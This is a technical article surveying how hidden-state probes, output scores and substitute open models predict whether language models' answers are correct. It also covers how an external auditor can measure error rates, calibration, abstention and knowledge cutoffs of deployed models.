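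A reasoning model's written reasoning is itself an informative output. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their hidden-state probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only 11 features of the reasoning text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

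Before evaluating the probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided that a probe must beat the best baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The intervals for the differences lay entirely between zero and 0.05, so the advantage was real but smaller than they had required. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved performance. Users of products that hide the reasoning don't have these text features, so their baseline would be below 0.77.

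The same study tested whether hidden states reveal how the reasoning failed. The researchers restarted each failed solution from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still succeed. Some problems were beyond the model from the start, while in other cases the model could have succeeded until one step made it fail. A classifier on internal activations separated these two kinds of failure better than the best baseline, by 0.055 for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller. But no single probe located the step that caused the failure better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning alone.

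*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) estimated the overlap between hidden states and outputs across 14 models. Controlling for the confidence in the token probabilities removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training. Output confidence is only part of a full output baseline, so a control as broad as Li, Ma and Wang's might remove more.

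### Forty-six estimators, no clear winner

The largest comparison of uncertainty scores, by Agnimo and colleagues, doesn't resolve the question, though it spans all three levels of access. Their 46 scores include 

- token probabilities and the entropy of the token distribution
- agreement among samples, with and without probabilities
- the model's judgment of its own answer
- attention patterns
- the distance between a hidden state and the states typical of a reference dataset.

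They tested these on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in four tasks: answering from a supplied document, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and declining to answer questions about things that don't exist. The tasks define errors differently. In the first task, a true statement counts as an error if the document doesn't support it, so a model could be marked wrong even when it is confident and factually correct.

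The link between uncertainty and errors varied widely and was often weak. Depending on the task and model, many scores worked or only a few did. The scores' rankings also changed a good deal, although several poor scores stayed near the bottom. Some of the competitive scores ranked the answers in much the same order despite large differences in compute, so a score that takes more compute doesn't necessarily add new information.

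The study provides limited evidence about activation access. Its hidden-state methods measure how unusual a state is, whereas the probes discussed here learn from answers marked right or wrong. It also compares scores individually instead of measuring what one adds to the others. Its main lesson for an auditor is that a score's success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another, whatever access the score requires.

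### Why the results disagree

The gap of 40% and the gain of 0.004 can both be correct, because they measure different things. Gekhman and colleagues rank many candidate answers to the same question, including answers the model would never give. Li, Ma and Wang compare the model's one reply to each question with its replies to other questions. Output scores often work across questions because they reflect how hard a question is, which doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

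Conversely, a perfect K doesn't imply that a probe is good for warning users about errors, which is what most auditors would want from it. The probe in the Volvo example ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives the right answer, "Volvo", a score of only 0.08. If answers to many questions were pooled and ranked by score, this right answer would probably fall below many wrong ones.

Training explains another part of the disagreement. The largest reported advantages for hidden states come from comparing a trained probe with untrained output scores. When both the probe and the output baseline were trained, their AUROCs differed by about 0.03 for physics problems, 0.03 to 0.04 for mathematical reasoning and 0.01 to 0.02 for multiple choice. The labels used to train a probe can also be used to train the output baseline, so including a trained baseline takes little extra work.

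Baselines also differ in how much information they include. The easiest for a probe to beat is the question's wording, which Kazei used. The hardest would be a complete list of token probabilities, which would contain practically everything in the last hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B computes its scores for about 152,000 tokens from just 2,048 numbers in that state, so anyone with all the scores could calculate the state from them. APIs return at most a few of these probabilities, and most output scores reduce them to one number per answer. Some of the information that researchers attribute to hidden states may therefore be present in the full output distribution but lost in the summary.

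Hidden states could improve the overall AUROC only slightly and still help a lot with the errors that matter most. The AUROC over all errors is an average of the AUROCs for different kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 20% of a model's errors are consistent errors, the most misleading kind, which the outputs detect no better than chance, and the outputs detect the rest with an AUROC of 0.95. The overall AUROC is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86. If hidden states raised the AUROC for consistent errors to 0.69 and changed nothing else, the overall AUROC would rise by only 0.038, to 0.898, even though hidden states would provide the only warning of consistent errors.

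The figure of 0.69 is realistic because Cheang and colleagues found the same value for Llama on errors caused by a strong but misleading association, where token probabilities were no better than guessing. They compared single scores, so it is still an open question whether hidden states would help beyond a full output baseline. Reporting the gain separately for consistent errors would be more informative than another overall average.

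Differences between models are harder to explain. Size alone doesn't account for the results on PopQA, because Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points from hidden states, far less than the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei suggests that post-training could be responsible. Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

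If this is right, it might also explain why Llama-3-8B had the smallest gap between its probe and its outputs in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Training a model to act on a signal of its own ignorance could strengthen that signal in the hidden states and make it more visible in the outputs. But hidden states helped Llama more than Qwen in Li, Ma and Wang's multiple-choice test, so no simple rule about model families fits all the results.

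### What small open models leave unknown

Nearly all the models in these comparisons have between 1 and 13 billion parameters. *Revealing economic facts* tested models with up to 70 billion, but didn't include a trained output baseline. The matched comparisons also cover only single replies, not long tasks in which an agent uses tools.

Hidden states plausibly add less in frontier models, because reasoning models already state more informative confidences than older models did. Training a model to report calibrated confidence seems mostly to change how the late layers turn an existing signal into words. After this training, the outputs would express more of that signal, so the hidden states would add less, even if the model had learned no new facts.

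Hidden states probably also add more for someone outside the company. Companies often hide their models' reasoning, and many models no longer return token probabilities. Both were important parts of the output baselines that did well against probes. Hidden states may therefore add a lot to what a user can see, even if they add little to everything the model writes.

Current studies can't separate these effects, because researchers rarely have outputs and hidden states from the same frontier model. For example, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured stated confidence on questions about facts, reasoning and unsafe behavior, and found AUROCs of 0.73 for a Claude Sonnet model and 0.68 for a Gemini model. For the methods that need activations, they had to use Qwen 3.5 9B. An AUROC of 0.73 leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a probe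 on a different model can't show how much Claude's own hidden states would help. Anthropic could find out with Li, Ma and Wang's design and fewer than 2,000 marked questions.

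## Can another model's activations replace the ones an outsider cannot see?

An outsider can't train a probe on Claude's or GPT-6's hidden states, because no frontier API returns them (*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). But anyone can run an open model, read its activations, and use them to predict whether the closed model is right. Researchers usually call the open model a surrogate, but we call it a substitute in this section.

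An auditor can give the substitute model only the question and measure its uncertainty about its own answer, or include the closed model's answer and measure how plausible the substitute rates that answer. If the closed model replies that Marie Curie was born in Russia, the first method measures the substitute's uncertainty about where she was born, and the second measures how likely it rates "Russia".

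### Borrowed confidence

The question-only method goes back to Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*. They collected closed models' answers to multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets. As the confidence in each answer, they used the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to the same question, even if the two answers differed. They also tried a mixture:

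confidence = (1 − α) × closed model's stated confidence + α × Llama 2's probability

The table gives average AUROCs.

| Model that answered | Its stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

Llama 2's probabilities helped a great deal in estimating GPT-3.5's confidence, but they hardly helped with GPT-4 unless they were combined with GPT-4's own stated confidence. Much of the gain from combining them came from breaking ties, because GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values and stated 0.9 for half of its answers. Giving Llama 2's probability a weight (α) of just 0.001, enough to order the tied answers, already produced an AUROC of 0.692. Newer models state more informative confidences, so combining the two may help less today.

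One model's confidence can help predict whether another model's answers are correct because models tend to find the same questions hard. Shrivastava and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between the questions that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered correctly, and 0.19 between GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 13B. The method fails when the two models have different weaknesses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, Llama 2's probability had an AUROC of 0.745 for its own answers but only about 0.54 for GPT-4's, plausibly because GPT-4 avoided many of the mistakes that Llama 2 made.

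### Showing the substitute the answer

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) compute the perplexity of one model's answer using a second model's token probabilities. In their example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 0.05 and the answer were one token long, the perplexity would be 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, a strong warning that the answer may be wrong. The second model only has to read the answer, which takes much less computation than writing one.

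This method can catch an error that the answering model repeats in every sample, as long as the second model doesn't share it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the answering model's own token probabilities. On TriviaQA, the answering model's own probabilities often did better. When Llama-3-8B answered with a supporting passage, its own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 for Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity.

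In the pairs that Gorbett and Jana report in most detail, the second model was always more accurate, so it partly served as an answer key. They found no correlation between the accuracy gap and the AUROC across their 15 MMLU pairs, but that is too few pairs to rule one out.

An outsider can use the substitute's hidden states in the same way. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) passed each question and answer through an open model other than the one that had answered, and trained a classifier on that open model's hidden states and token entropies. They compared it with a classifier that used the answering model's own hidden states and entropies. Gemma-7B processed the answers from the two Llama models, and Llama 2 7B processed Gemma's.

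| Model that answered | TriviaQA: substitute | TriviaQA: own states | MMLU: substitute | MMLU: own states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.765 | 0.833 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.925 | 0.897 | 0.732 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.843 | 0.874 | 0.766 | 0.830 |

Gemma's activations did better than Llama 2's own, possibly because Gemma knew more of the answers. For the other two models, the substitute came close to the models' own activations on TriviaQA but fell 0.06 to 0.07 behind on MMLU. The MMLU figures are more reliable because Liu and colleagues graded TriviaQA answers by word overlap. A classifier that used only the answering model's token probabilities and entropies also beat the substitute for these two models on MMLU, with AUROCs of 0.776 and 0.793.

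Invented names in long answers are easier for an outsider to detect. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five open models and tested each probe on text from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of the probe trained for the model that wrote the text. This fits the earlier finding that such errors are concentrated on obscure subjects, whose obscurity any model can detect. *Trust in One Round* (2026), which passes GPT-4o's answers through a small text encoder, likewise attributes much of the useful signal to the text and does not claim to reconstruct GPT-4o's hidden states.

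### Checking the actions of frontier agents

The most recent work applies the idea to agents, where a mistake can cause damage before anyone notices it. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, had open models score the tool calls and code of five models, including two from an unnamed closed frontier family. One of their scores asks how much the user's request raises the probability of each value in a tool call:

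score = log P(value | everything) − log P(value | everything except the request)

Suppose an agent issues a refund. The substitute gives the currency "USD" a probability of 0.9 with or without the customer's message, so the currency scores 0 and provides no evidence either way. The order number has a probability of 0.6 with the message and 0.001 without it, so it scores log(0.6/0.001) = 6.4. If the agent had copied the order number incorrectly, the substitute would give the incorrect number a low probability even with the message, and the score would be far lower.

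The two closed models repeated the same call in 94% to 96% of resampled cases, which left little disagreement to measure. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, while the substitute's scores reached 0.72 to 0.77. The substitute's advantage over the models' stated confidence was less consistent. Over five datasets combined, its yes-or-no verdict was only 0.022 better. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, a larger open model reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the closed model's stated confidence. The method failed on a benchmark where most errors were actions the agent failed to take, because there was no call to score.

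### One predictor for many models

A model may have no special advantage in judging its own answers if so much of the signal is visible from outside. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which MMLU questions each of the two would get right.

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen: question only | Question and answer | Predicting Llama: question only | Question and answer |
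|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen's activations predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama's own did, by 0.087 in AUROC when the predictors had access to the answers. Qwen is more accurate on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), and being able to answer correctly evidently helped more than having written the reply. Without the answers, the two models' activations were nearly equally predictive.

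Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers of eight models. They compared it with eight specialists, each built on the same base model but trained on one model's answers. The general predictor's AUROC was 0.041 higher on average. It also worked on models missing from its training data, scoring 0.876 on Phi-3-mini and 0.877 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for specialists trained on those models.

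This helps an auditor, who can collect marked answers from many models, including closed ones, without anyone's permission. However, the general predictor was trained on eight times as many answers as each specialist, which may explain its lead. Moving it to a new dataset was harder than moving it to a new model. When it was trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, its AUROC held at 0.896, but its calibration error was 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced that error to 0.031.

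The specialists were fine-tuned language models that took text as input, so beating them doesn't show that a general predictor would beat a probe on the target's own hidden states. The experiments also averaged over all questions, most of which are easy or hard for every model.

### Isolating the questions where models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that this averaging hides information a model has about itself. They studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each target model, they trained logistic probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. The self-probe used the target's own hidden states. The outside probes used hidden states from the other two models or from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which represents text as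 numbers and doesn't answer questions. Every probe used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the target began its answer.

On the full test sets, the outside probes did about as well as the self-probes. Only Gemma's self-probe was reliably better, and only on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models, so its advantage could come from a better representation of the question.

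The full test sets are a problem because the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If their errors were unrelated, two models that are each right 60% of the time would match on 52%. If Gemma's hidden states contain a signal that it has recalled a fact, Llama probably knows the fact too, so a probe on Gemma can use that signal to predict Llama's success without learning anything about Llama.

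Ashuach and colleagues therefore also compared the probes on only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On these questions, a signal that Gemma will succeed wrongly suggests that Llama will too.

They used the probes trained on all the questions rather than retraining them on the disagreements, where Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong. Retraining would have invalidated the test, because a probe on Gemma's activations could learn to predict whether Gemma is right, reverse that prediction, and appear to detect what Llama knows.

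The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers.

| Dataset | Gemma: all questions | Gemma: disagreements | Llama: all questions | Llama: disagreements | Qwen: all questions | Qwen: disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.002 | +0.032 | −0.005 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | +0.018 | +0.034 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
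| HotpotQA | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| MATH | −0.006 | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.011 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| GSM1K | −0.025 | −0.035 | −0.014 | +0.012 | −0.011 | −0.060 |

On disagreements, the self-probe performed better in all nine factual comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. It had no consistent advantage in mathematics, but each pair of models had only 142 to 216 disagreements on GSM1K, too few to measure small differences.

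The paper's figure of about 5% for the factual advantage is the share of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score that the self-probe closed, not a gain of 0.05 in AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the outside probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53, a gain of 0.034 that closed 6.8% of the gap. Self-probe AUROCs calculated from the published numbers range from roughly 0.50 to 0.57 across the nine factual comparisons. The target's hidden states contained some private information about these questions, but far too little for a user to know which answers to trust.

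Averaging over layers makes the advantage look smaller because the early layers had almost none. The advantage became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model. With the best layer for each probe, the gain on factual disagreements was 0.030 to 0.081. This pattern fits the idea that the private signal comes from recalling facts, which happens gradually as the model processes the question.

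The full test sets give a better estimate of what an auditor would lose by using a substitute than the gap on disagreements does. On the full sets, the loss was at most 0.021 with averaged layers and 0.031 with the best ones. Selecting only disagreements makes the other model's private signal misleading on every question, which lowers the outside probe's score as well as revealing what the self-probe adds. An auditor also couldn't select these questions in advance, because that requires knowing which answers are right.

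The mathematical result has two possible explanations. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any competent model can represent. The other explanation is that their probes read the hidden state before the model wrote its solution of up to 2,048 tokens, and that state may contain no sign of a mistake the model later makes partway through. A probe that also read the solution might find a private signal in mathematics too.

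### What a substitute can and can't pick up

Much of the shared signal seems to reflect how familiar the topic is. Probes can detect an obscure name or an advanced topic just as well from a substitute's activations as from the closed model's. Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns and trained new probes on what was left. These probes kept about 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, and 54% on Mintaka. They kept none of it on GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems.

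A substitute model can't detect which particular facts the closed model has learned. Suppose the closed model's training data included a local newspaper that reported where a minor footballer was born, but the substitute's data didn't mention him. The substitute then gives a low confidence and raises a false alarm. In the opposite case, only the substitute has learned the birthplace. If it is given only the question, its confidence is high and it misses the closed model's error. If it is also given the answer, it can catch the error because it assigns the wrong town a low probability. Showing the substitute the answer therefore fixes the second failure but not the first, because the answer doesn't reveal that the closed model was trained on the newspaper.

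A substitute that uses only the question also gives every answer to that question the same score, so it can't help choose between two attempts. The closed model's own hidden states might help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes on hidden states from early in a model's reasoning. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the hidden states added little to comparisons across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

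### When the closed model is much stronger

Substitution becomes harder as the closed model becomes more accurate than the substitute. Suppose a substitute answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the auditor flags the other 40 as likely errors by the closed model. If the closed model answers 65 correctly and all 35 of its errors are among the flagged questions, the flags have an AUROC of 0.96. If the closed model improves to 95 correct answers and its five errors are still among the flagged questions, the AUROC falls to 0.82 and 35 of the 40 flags are false. This is a favorable case, because the substitute also gets wrong every question that the closed model does. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the AUROC would be 0.5.

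Experiments show the same tendency. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models of different sizes to judge answers to MMLU questions. The 27-billion-parameter model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been 78.8% accurate. The 4-billion-parameter model judged these answers with 79.4% accuracy, and the 27-billion-parameter model judged them with 82.5% accuracy. The larger model judged the smaller one's answers with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 68.7% when the smaller model judged its own. Obeso and colleagues likewise found that every probe did worse on text from larger models, probably because the smaller models lacked the knowledge to verify it.

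A very weak substitute provides almost no information. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small models to choose which of a stronger model's answers were most worth marking. Gemma 3 1B got 25% of MMLU questions right, the same as guessing, and its choices were no better than random selection.

A smaller model's activations seem to be a workable substitute when the size gap is moderate. Ashuach and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen-3-32B as the target, and the best probe on a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters predicted Qwen's correctness slightly better than a probe on Qwen's own activations on all five full test sets. The probe on Qwen's own activations still had a small advantage on factual disagreements in TriviaQA and HotpotQA. It is unknown how far this result extends to closed frontier models, because the comparison requires the target's weights.

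The gap also matters less for some tasks than for others. Zhao and colleagues found that a scorer twice as large was no better at judging the values in a tool call from their probabilities, but it gave better yes-or-no verdicts on whole calls. Checking that an order number matches the customer's message takes little knowledge, so a modest open model can do it for a much stronger agent. To check an obscure fact or a research-level proof, a model needs much of the knowledge or skill that produced it, so an auditor should use the strongest open model available and measure its AUROC on marked answers from the closed model before relying on it.

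## What can an external auditor establish about a deployed model's knowledge?

An external auditor can ask a deployed model as many questions as the budget allows, grade the answers, and use a substitute model to flag doubtful ones. Querying works well for measuring how often the model is wrong on a given set of questions, but it is a poor way to show that the model doesn't know something.

| Claim | What the auditor needs | How well queries support it |
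|---|---|---|
| The model gets a certain share of a defined set of questions wrong | A random sample from the set and reliable marks | Well, within a margin that the auditor can calculate |
| Its stated confidence is calibrated on that set | The same, with enough answers at each level of confidence | Fairly well, with wider margins |
| It has learned a particular fact | Right answers to questions that are hard to guess | Well, if nothing in the prompt gives the answer away |
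| It has not learned a particular fact | Failure under every way of asking | Poorly |
| It declines to answer out of ignorance rather than withholding | A method that would bring the answer out if it were there | Withholding is sometimes provable, ignorance hardly ever |

### An error rate and its margin

Suppose an auditor draws 500 questions at random from the 100,000 that a company's customers asked last month, puts each one to the model once, and finds 40 wrong answers. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a standard error of

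√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) = 0.012

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.4 percentage points, so the error rate on the full set is probably between 5.6% and 10.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If the auditor finds no errors in 500 answers, the rate is probably below 0.6%, because a model with a 0.6% error rate would answer 500 questions without a mistake only 5% of the time.

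The margin accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn from that set. Next month's customers may ask about other things, and an auditor who used questions compiled from trivia websites would learn little about how well the model answers any customers' questions. The margin is also much wider for small subsets. If 25 of the 500 questions concern drug doses and the model gets two of them wrong, the error rate is again 8%, but the 95% interval runs from 1% to 26%.

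Related questions provide less information than unrelated ones. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested what models know about a 2025 reform that merged most of Vietnam's provinces. One of their test sets asks about 80 wards (the smallest administrative units) in 24 old provinces. If the 80 wards were separate facts, a model that got none right could still have a true success rate as high as 4.5%. But wards from the same old province share an answer, so Phan and Nguyen treat the sample as 24 facts, which raises the limit to 14.2%.

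Marking errors add a bias that more questions won't remove. If the marker gets each mark wrong with probability *g*, then

measured error rate = true error rate × (1 − 2g) + g

If a model's true error rate is 8% and the marker is wrong 3% of the time, the measured error rate is 10.5%. This shift is larger than the sampling margin, and it is largest for accurate models, because more of their answers are right and can be wrongly marked as errors. The auditor can estimate the marker's error rate, *g*, by marking a random sample of answers by hand.

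The calculation also assumes that one model, with the same settings, answered all 500 requests and is still the model that customers use. One reply per question is enough to estimate an average, but not to predict which questions the model will get wrong. When Phan and Nguyen repeated the same 80 questions three times on four models, overall rates varied by up to 10 points between runs. In two cases, fewer than 60% of the questions got the same mark in all three runs. A defensible report of the 8% therefore includes the endpoint, the dates, the prompt, the question set and the marking rule.

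Measuring calibration takes more answers, because each level of confidence needs enough of its own. If the model states 90% confidence in 100 of its 500 answers and gets 90 of them right, the margin of error is 5.9 points, so its true accuracy at that confidence could be 85%. Chance also inflates the overall calibration error. If the answers are split into ten groups of 50, with accuracies between 50% and 90%, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of roughly 0.03 to 0.06 between confidence and accuracy. A measured calibration error of 0.05 on 500 answers is therefore not enough to show that a model is miscalibrated.

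### Accuracy and abstention in the latest models

The best-known measurement of this kind on current models is AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model has no search tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted, which gives two scores besides plain accuracy:

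net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, which is the score for declining every question. Scores have risen quickly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67. The table shows the progress of Anthropic's models. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two scores, so they are subject to rounding.

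| Model and setting | Test version | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 1.0 | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (September 2026) | 1.0 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort (December 2026) | 1.1 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The September figures come from an earlier results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, where GPT-6 Astra narrowly led with a net score of 44. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the new one is harder, so an easier test doesn't explain the rise from 43 to 67. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, and version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, on which most models score lower.

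Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than last year's models did. But when it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it declines, despite the instruction to decline. This may be partly because of the scoring. A model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − (1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, the model should answer only when *p* is above 0.9. An auditor who cares about medical advice can't tell from the net score how the model would behave under this stricter rule, and would have to test it with different instructions.

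Two variants of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model can distinguish questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. A model that declines to answer nearly every question also has a low rate, so the hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

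Artificial Analysis runs each model through the questions once. On 3,000 questions, an accuracy of 79% has a sampling margin of about 1.5 points, so the one-point differences between Claude Fable 5.2's effort settings may be due to chance. Jackson and colleagues repeated the original test ten times on some models and found a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1. This figure reflects only how much a model's answers change between runs, not how much its score would change with different questions. Because Jackson and colleagues filtered the questions for difficulty, the error rate on the test doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get wrong answers.

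A model may decline questions it could answer correctly. To find out how often it does, an auditor can ask the declined questions again and require a best guess. If the model gets only 5% of them right, declining was reasonable, but if it gets 60% right, it was too cautious and its accuracy score understated its knowledge.

### Finding a fact and failing to find it

A right answer is strong evidence of knowledge if a guess would almost certainly have failed. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is, includes a question about when Adan Canto died. The answer is January 8, 2024, and someone who knew only the year would have one chance in 366 of guessing the day. Repeating the question adds little evidence, because a model can repeat a lucky guess. Right answers to several separate questions about the same event are much less likely to be luck.

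The auditor also has to make sure that the answer didn't come from a search tool or from the question. Phan and Nguyen found that 779 of their 7,995 questions already contained the new name of a ward, so a model could copy it. A question can also hint at the answer without containing it. When the question mentioned the reorganization, the model MiniMax-M3 went from naming none of the new provinces to naming 43% of them, probably because it worked out that provinces had merged and guessed a neighbor. When the question gave only a date after the reform, it named at most 8%.

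Failures are much weaker evidence, as the Vietnamese reform shows. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province until July 2025, when Ho Chi Minh City absorbed the province. Phan and Nguyen asked models which province such addresses belong to, and counted a model as knowing about the reform if it named the new province for at least half of them when the question began "After the 2025 reorganization". Of 67 models, 20 passed. Without that opening, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Most of their other answers named the old province or both.

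Including a date often led models to give the new province. When the question began with "As of" and a recent month, six of the 20 models gave it every time. The position of the date also mattered. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never named only the old province. An auditor who asked without giving a date or mentioning the reform would have reported most of these models as out of date. Mentioning the reform would have made the auditor overstate how up to date the answers are for a user who types an old address.

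A right reply can be much stronger evidence that a model knows a fact than a wrong reply is that it doesn't. Suppose a model that has learned a fact gives it in 11% of its replies to a plain question, and a model that hasn't learned it guesses right once in 1,000 replies. One right reply then multiplies the odds that the model knows the fact by 110, while one wrong reply multiplies them by 0.89. If the replies are independent, ten wrong ones still leave the odds at about a third of their original value. If the wording triggers the same outdated answer every time, repeating the question adds no evidence.

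The marking rule can also make a model look ignorant. A strict marker would count only the 2% of plain questions for which Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone, but 86% of its answers mentioned the new province. It usually gave the old province and then added that the map had changed.

An auditor can strengthen the claim that a model doesn't know a fact by trying many wordings, offering the right answer among several options, and checking that the model picks it no more often than chance. This still shows only that no prompt in the test brought the fact out. Sampling many answers doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact either, because researchers with access to hidden states have found signs of right answers that a model never produced in 1,000 samples.

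### Where a model's knowledge stops

Dates are better evidence that a model doesn't know something, since a model without search can't have learned about an event that happened after its training data ended. Companies sometimes publish a cutoff date, but an auditor can also estimate it. In October 2025, *LLMLagBench* had 1,713 questions. Each was about a news event from the previous five years, and nobody could have answered it reliably before the event. A model's accuracy should drop for events after its training data ends, so the benchmark looks for statistically significant drops. If the questions were spread evenly, there would be about 29 per month, and the accuracy for one month would have a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The method can therefore date a sharp drop to within a month or two, but it would date a gradual decline less precisely.

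An auditor can also estimate a model's training cutoff from token probabilities. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) does this with a technique that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. The technique compares the model's perplexity on versions of the same documents from successive months. The month with the lowest relative perplexity is the estimated cutoff, because that version best matches the training data. The auditor needs the model's probability for a text they supply, so the technique doesn't work on the many closed models that no longer return logprobs.

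A single date can be misleading. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* also tested two small open models on 18 facts that change regularly, with three phrasings of each. The models were up to date on some facts and years behind on others. GPT-6's knowledge of a single event, the Vietnamese reform, was similarly uneven. Without any hint, it named the successor of all 29 provinces that were merged into a province with another name, but it named the new ward in only 40% of cases, even when the question mentioned the reform. News reports covered the new provinces widely, while the new wards appear mostly in long official tables.

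The estimated cutoff also depends on the kind of question. When a fact such as an address or an office holder changes, a model may give the old answer even though it has learned the new one. Questions about events such as a death or a shooting avoid this problem because they have no earlier answer. Of the 13 Claude models that Phan and Nguyen tested, the nine most recent had learned about the reform, but only two of those nine gave the new province alone in more than 10% of plain questions. A test built from changed facts would therefore have placed the cutoff of the other seven too early.

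### Estimating what the sample missed

Statisticians have long used the number of species seen only once in a survey to estimate how many species the survey missed. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models with a method called KnowSum.

1. Give the model the same request many times, for example to list 20 mathematical theorems.
2. Check every name against outside sources and discard the invented ones.
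3. Merge different names for the same theorem.
4. Count how many theorems came up exactly once, exactly twice, and so on.
5. Estimate from these counts how many new ones further requests would produce.

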